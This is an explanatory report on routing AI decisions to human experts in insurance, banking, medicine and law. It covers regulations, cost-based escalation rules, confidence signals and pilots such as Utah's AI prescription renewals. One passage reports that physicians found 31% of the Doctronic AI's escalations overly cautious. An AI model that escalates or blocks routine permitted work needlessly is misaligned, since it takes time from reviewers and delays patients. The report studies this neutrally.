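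On 4 November the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the administration's new term for AI. The framework's 16 components include testing, performance monitoring and human oversight. The OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to the harm a failure could do, however sophisticated the technology is. By this reasoning, a simple program that can make payments may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

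The OCC's framework gives examiners questions to consider but doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has also published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). None of these documents sets a pass mark for a language model.

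### What US insurance regulators require

State regulators supervise US insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI. States that adopt it ask insurers to keep a written programme for their AI systems, including validation and testing. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to the NAIC (2026), and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance. The other 22 states had neither.

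The bulletin tells insurers how to use AI in line with existing laws on governance and unfair practices. It is not itself a law or a regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* explains. An insurer that wrongly denies claims because of a faulty model could therefore break the law even in a state that never adopted the bulletin.

Regulators are also testing a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind its models. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, joined a pilot planned for March to September 2026, according to Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. The NAIC (2026) reports that the states have used the tool in examinations of insurers'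 finances and treatment of customers.

The pilot has since grown, according to the headline of Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. A revised version was due for a vote in November, according to Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software. If regulators adopt it, every state insurance department will be able to use it. Without waiting for other states, California's insurance department asked insurers in November how they use AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

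## When should a case go to a human expert?

A case should go to a human expert when the expected cost of an uncaught error is higher than the cost of a review. Comparing the two requires a reliable estimate of how likely the model is to be right, but the signals available for estimating this are weak in professional work. In a test on clinical audits, even the best systems got about one in six cases wrong in the half they were most confident about. A firm should therefore send some kinds of case to an expert regardless of the model's confidence, and use confidence only to sort the rest.

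### The basic rule

Suppose the small-business insurer's model recommends paying a claim, and the chance that it is right is p. A review costs R, and an error that nobody catches costs E. Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p) × E. If the reviewer catches every error, a review replaces that loss with a cost of R, so it is worth having when R < (1 − p) × E, which means

p < 1 − R/E

If an expert review costs $50 per claim and an error costs $5,000, the break-even accuracy is 99%. A model that is right 98% of the time shouldn't decide these claims alone, because its two errors in every 100 claims would cost $10,000, while reviewing all 100 would cost $5,000.

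C. K. Chow derived the general form of this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces current research on when a model should abstain back to Chow's work. The system doesn't need to know the exact probability for each case, only whether it is above or below the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 80%, a case at 88% is treated the same as one at 96%.

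Reviewers miss some errors, as the trials with doctors showed. If they miss a share m, a review prevents only (1 − m) of the expected loss, and the rule becomes

p < 1 − R/((1 − m) × E)

At m = 0.4 the threshold falls from 99% to about 98.3%, because a review that misses errors is less useful. The unreviewed claims are no safer than before.

Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If they do this to a share w of the right answers, each review adds an expected loss of w × p × E. If w is 1%, the threshold drops to 96.7%. An insurer that ignores these errors will therefore send its reviewers too many cases.

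### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the model reports 99% confidence on each of 1,000 claims. If it is right 99% of the time, ten claims are wrong and the errors cost $50,000. Reviewing all the claims would cost the same, so the insurer gains nothing by doing it. If the model is actually right 90% of the time, 100 claims are wrong and the errors cost $500,000. Perfect reviewers would have caught them all for $50,000. With reviewers who miss 40% of errors, reviews and missed errors together would have cost $250,000, half the cost of trusting the model.

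A nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol's gap on questions about documents. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies Chow's rule to an agent that answers questions from clinical databases, and corrects the agent's confidence against past results before comparing it with the threshold. To support a confidence figure of 99% this way, the insurer would need about 300 past claims at that confidence level without a single error, by the rule of three.

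### Coverage and the error rate

If the insurer sorts claims by the model's confidence and lets the model decide only the surest ones, coverage falls and so, with luck, does the error rate. In this hypothetical example, the model makes 80 errors in 1,000 claims, and the reviewers catch every error they see:

| Claims the model decides alone | Errors among them | Error rate | Cost of errors and reviews |
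|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | $400,000 |
| The surest 950 | 50 | 5.3% | $252,500 |
| The surest 800 | 20 | 2.5% | $110,000 |
| The surest 500 | 5 | 1.0% | $50,000 |
| None | 0 | – | $50,000 |

The insurer should look at the error rate of the last group of claims it lets through, because the average can mislead. At 80% coverage the average is 2.5%, but the 300 claims between the surest 500 and the surest 800 contain 15 errors, a rate of 5%. Reviewing those 300 costs $15,000 and saves $75,000.

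*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the system reads a patient's record and decides whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and states its confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, then tested it on the other half. They assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right, and required the system and reviewers together to get at least 76% right overall.

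In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| System | Right on all cases | Right on the surest half | AUROC | Cases sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 83.7% | 0.65 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 83.7% | 0.68 | 29.6% |
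| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 79.2% | 0.60 | 39.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 79.8% | 0.71 | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 74.5% | 0.56 | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review because its confidence predicts its errors less well. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were essentially unrelated, so a firm can't assume that the most accurate model's confidence is also the best guide to which cases need review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the requirement without sending every case to review.

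A threshold also looks better than it is on the cases used to choose it. When Chatrath and colleagues set thresholds to hit the target exactly, only 46% of them passed on new cases, compared with 95% when they aimed five points higher. GLM 5.2 still failed. It reached 76.2% and sent only 10.9% of cases to review, but with 375 test cases its true rate could have been as low as 72.5%.

All these systems predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and newer ones may do better. But an error rate of 16% on the half of cases with the highest confidence is so far above 1% that an insurer with the costs in the example shouldn't let any of the tested systems decide half its cases.

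### Signals from the model itself

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, since it only requires prompting the model for it. But its usefulness was limited in the clinical test, where the best AUROC was about 0.7. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, catching 90% of the wrong answers at that AUROC means reviewing about 70% of the right ones. At an AUROC of 0.9, it would mean reviewing about 30%.

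Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This works well when there are only a few possible answers, such as "pay" or "deny". For free text, a program first has to group answers that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

Semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in a group) × ln(share)

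If seven answers in ten are "yes, the policy covers the leak" and three are "no", the entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or about 0.61. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

Unanimous errors are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested these signals at the bank BNY. In 39% to 99% of the cases where the model hallucinated, depending on the dataset, all its answers had the same meaning. The 99% came from summaries of financial texts with easily confused names. *Semantic Energy* (2025) confirms that when all the answers mean the same thing, semantic entropy is exactly at chance in telling right answers from wrong ones.

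Some systems also show the probability the model gave to each word it wrote. These probabilities can reveal uncertainty even when the model gives the same answer every time, but a model can also give high probabilities to an answer that is consistently wrong. In the BNY tests, between 21% and 56% of hallucinations repeated in every answer looked less uncertain by this measure than a typical good answer.

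| Signal | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Finance and law questions, GPT-5.4 | 0.51 |
| Word probabilities | The same questions, GPT-5.4 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | Financial summaries, GPT-5.4 | 0.49 |
| Word probabilities | Financial summaries, GPT-5.4 | 0.56 |
| Graded similarity between answers | Financial summaries, GPT-5.4 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | Medical questions, small open models | 0.65–0.77 |

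The medical results come from *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) and the rest from Pawar and colleagues. The graded measure scores how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups, so it can pick up small differences between summaries. No signal was best everywhere, and most differences between the leading methods were within the margin of error, so a firm has to test them on its own cases.

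*BEACON* (2026) raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.81 by combining semantic entropy with other measures, such as whether the answer changes when someone rewords the question. Even at 0.81, on the same bell-curve assumption, catching 90% of the errors would mean also reviewing about half of the right answers.

### Signals from outside the model

Asking several different models guards against one model repeating its own mistake. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools answers from a group of models and calculates the entropy across all of them. Direct evidence from the professions is limited, but in the trial where three models rated ChatGPT's diagnostic advice, doctors who saw the ratings did better. Comparing answers can't reveal an error that all the models share. Models are trained on much of the same public text, so if most insurers cover a certain kind of loss and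 this insurer doesn't, the models may all wrongly recommend paying.

A separate checker is a second model that reads the file and the draft and looks for mistakes. In PRBench, the LLM judge agreed with experts about 80% of the time, but it was grading against an expert's rubric. A checker will probably do worse on a live claim, where it has no rubric. It may also accept the draft's reading of the facts, for the same reasons people do. To reduce that risk, the insurer could have the checker decide the claim before it sees the draft.

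Source verification compares the draft with the documents it relies on. A program can check whether each quotation appears in the cited document, which would have exposed the false quotations in the *Fivehouse* brief. A model can then judge whether the cited passage supports the draft's claim. In the legal test, a GPT-5 agent found 84% of the planted citation errors, though it struggled with the subtle ones.

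Of these signals, this one works best when a model is consistently wrong, because the evidence doesn't depend on what any model believes. But it covers only what the draft says. If a recommendation on the bakery quotes the guidelines accurately but leaves out the tenants upstairs, every quotation will match and the check will miss the omission.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods turn a weak signal into a statistical guarantee. Suppose the insurer has 99 past claims with known right answers, and the model gives a probability to each of three decisions (pay, deny or ask for more information). The method works like this:

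1. For each past claim, calculate a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right decision.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
3. For a new claim, list every decision whose surprise score is at or below the cutoff.
4. If the list contains exactly one decision, let the model make it. Otherwise, escalate.

If the new claim comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them. It therefore falls within the first 90 places at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the list contains the right decision. The proof works for any model, even a badly calibrated one, but a poor model produces long lists and escalates more often. Chatrath and colleagues note that researchers have adapted such methods to language models, including models whose word probabilities users can't see.

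However, the guarantee holds on average across all claims, so it may not hold for the claims that the model decides alone. If 5% of claims are hard, the insurer could have a valid 95% guarantee even if the list omits the right decision for every hard claim. Calculating a separate cutoff for hard claims would fix this, but the insurer would have to collect more of them.

The guarantee does not hold for unfamiliar cases. If a storm doubles the share of hard claims to 10%, the model in that example drops to 90%, with no warning. A claim under new policy wording has no counterpart among the 99, so their scores provide no information about it. Specialist cases are often unfamiliar in this way, and the insurer wants a guarantee most for those cases.

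*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a related design for LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. A cheap model judges first and passes the comparison to a stronger model if its confidence is too low. The user picks a level of agreement with human judges, and the method guarantees that level for the comparisons it decides. On a set where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while deciding almost 80% of the comparisons. It makes the same assumption that new cases resemble those used to set the thresholds. Agreement with human judges is also a lower standard than correctness.

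### Triggers that ignore confidence

A fixed trigger sends every case of a given kind to an expert, even when the model is confident in a wrong answer. An insurer might escalate every claim above a certain amount, every denial of medical care, every file with a missing document, and every case from a jurisdiction where it hasn't tested the model.

Chow's rule implies a trigger based on claim size. If a review costs $50, the confidence threshold is 90% when an error costs $500, but 99.9% when it costs $50,000, and no signal described here can support 99.9% confidence. The insurer can use its own tests to set the size limit. If a model has no failures on 150 hard claims, its failure rate could still be 2%, so the insurer should review every hard claim on which an error could cost more than $2,500 ($50 / 0.02).

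An ordinary program can check some triggers, such as the amount or the name of a drug, but the model has to detect others. Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions in Utah. Its AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A request for a human is easy to recognise, but a patient may describe mania as feeling better than ever, and the model won't escalate the case if it doesn't recognise the mania.

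Triggers also miss hard cases that nobody thought to list, and they send experts many easy ones. It therefore makes sense to apply the triggers first, use confidence signals on the remaining cases, and have an expert check a random sample of the cases that neither step flagged to see what was missed.

### Medical advice that a physician must approve

Google built a version of its medical chatbot AMIE that may question patients but not advise them. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

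1. The chatbot interviews the patient, while a second AI agent removes any individual medical advice from its replies.
2. The system writes a structured note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician reads the note and the conversation, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up with the patient.

The researchers tested the system on 60 scenarios with patient actors. Physicians accepted its message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. The acceptance rate was the same for nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same rules, but only 80% for early-career doctors. Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing the AI's work than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation.

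The physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in 6.7% of scenarios and worsened it in 21.7%, so on diagnosis alone these reviews did more harm than good. In terms of Chow's rule, w was larger than the share of cases that review improved. Independent doctors also judged the reviewing physician's decision appropriate in only half of the AI's scenarios.

The physicians were new to this way of working, and the researchers say the study probably underestimates clinicians. A physician's approval also has value beyond the diagnosis, because the physician takes responsibility and can arrange to see the patient. Still, the results are a reason to measure what reviewers change, and whether the changes help, before counting their approval as a safeguard.

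### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than most places in planning to remove the doctor from routine decisions. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

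In the first phase of Doctronic's Utah pilot, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

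At those rates, out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals and escalate the other 280. A physician would question about 65 of the renewals, and about 87 of the escalations would be unnecessary. The state's AI office said that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would reduce unnecessary escalations, but unless the system also gets better at identifying renewals a physician would question, it would approve more of those too.

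The AI's agreement rate with physicians rises to 97% if approval of the renewal by either of two physicians counts as agreement. But the second physician seems to have reviewed only cases where the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the approvals, they would probably have questioned some of them. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports a fairer comparison, in which physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

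The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state has started an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

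In the second phase, the AI can send renewals straight to the pharmacist, and Doctronic will check 10% of cases. Checking a sample can measure the error rate but won't prevent most errors. If ten renewals in 1,000 are wrong, the sample will include about one of them.

The state has tightened the conditions for reaching that phase. Originally, Doctronic could move on after 250 prescriptions in total, most of which could have been for a few common drugs. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Testing hard claims separately from routine ones follows the same principle.

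Physicians must agree with Legion Health's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system with four disagreements in 250 would pass the first stage, although its true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.7%. Nine disagreements in 1,000 would pass the second, although the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of both targets, though its AI handles a much wider range of drugs.

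The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, warning that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that board members had learned of the pilot from the news. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that in October the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review.

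Banks and insurers don't seem to have published comparable results from live use. The BNY study tested signals on benchmark questions and didn't measure what happened when staff reviewed the flagged answers.

### How much can reviewers handle?

Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, but a firm has a limited number of experts, and sending them more cases leaves less time for each. Suppose the insurer in the coverage table handles 20,000 claims a year and has 2,000 hours of expert time. It could use that time in two ways:

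| Claims escalated | Time per claim | Errors among them | Share caught | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (the least sure 20%) | 30 minutes | 1,200 | 60% | 720 |
| 10,000 (the least sure 50%) | 12 minutes | 1,500 | 30% | 450 |

The catch rates are invented, but escalating more cases can let more errors through if hurrying makes reviewers much less careful. Errors also make up 30% of the smaller set of cases, compared with 15% of the larger one, which should help reviewers stay alert.

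The review workload can rise steeply as a firm demands more reliability. In the clinical audits, Claude Sonnet 5 needed experts to review about 30% of cases to meet the 76% target, but every system needed them to review more than 90% to meet a target of 85%. No system could have exceeded 90% reliability, because the researchers assumed that the reviewers were right only 90% of the time. That assumption may be optimistic, since escalated cases tend to be harder than average.

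A firm should count its available review hours before it sets a threshold. If the experts can't properly review all the cases they would receive, the firm can hire more experts or give the model fewer kinds of work. Letting the model decide more cases alone would also clear the backlog, but the extra errors would cost more than the reviews.

### Where the law requires a person

In some fields, the law requires a human expert for certain decisions. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity for a health plan or insurer. That person must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Software may still help to approve care, but any potential denial, where a mistake can leave a patient without treatment, must go to a professional.

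US lawyers remain responsible for work they produce with AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, says that they can't leave tasks requiring professional judgement to an AI tool alone. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a sample of contracts, for example, may not have to read every contract in the full set. Lawyers must check every citation in a court filing, however, because they have a separate duty not to mislead the court. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

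The EU's AI Act classes two financial uses of AI as high-risk: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A firm that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require them to decide every case. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

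EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Neither law would help the bakery much, because property insurance isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list and data protection law generally protects people, not companies. The insurer mostly has to decide for itself when an expert should step in on a claim like the bakery's.
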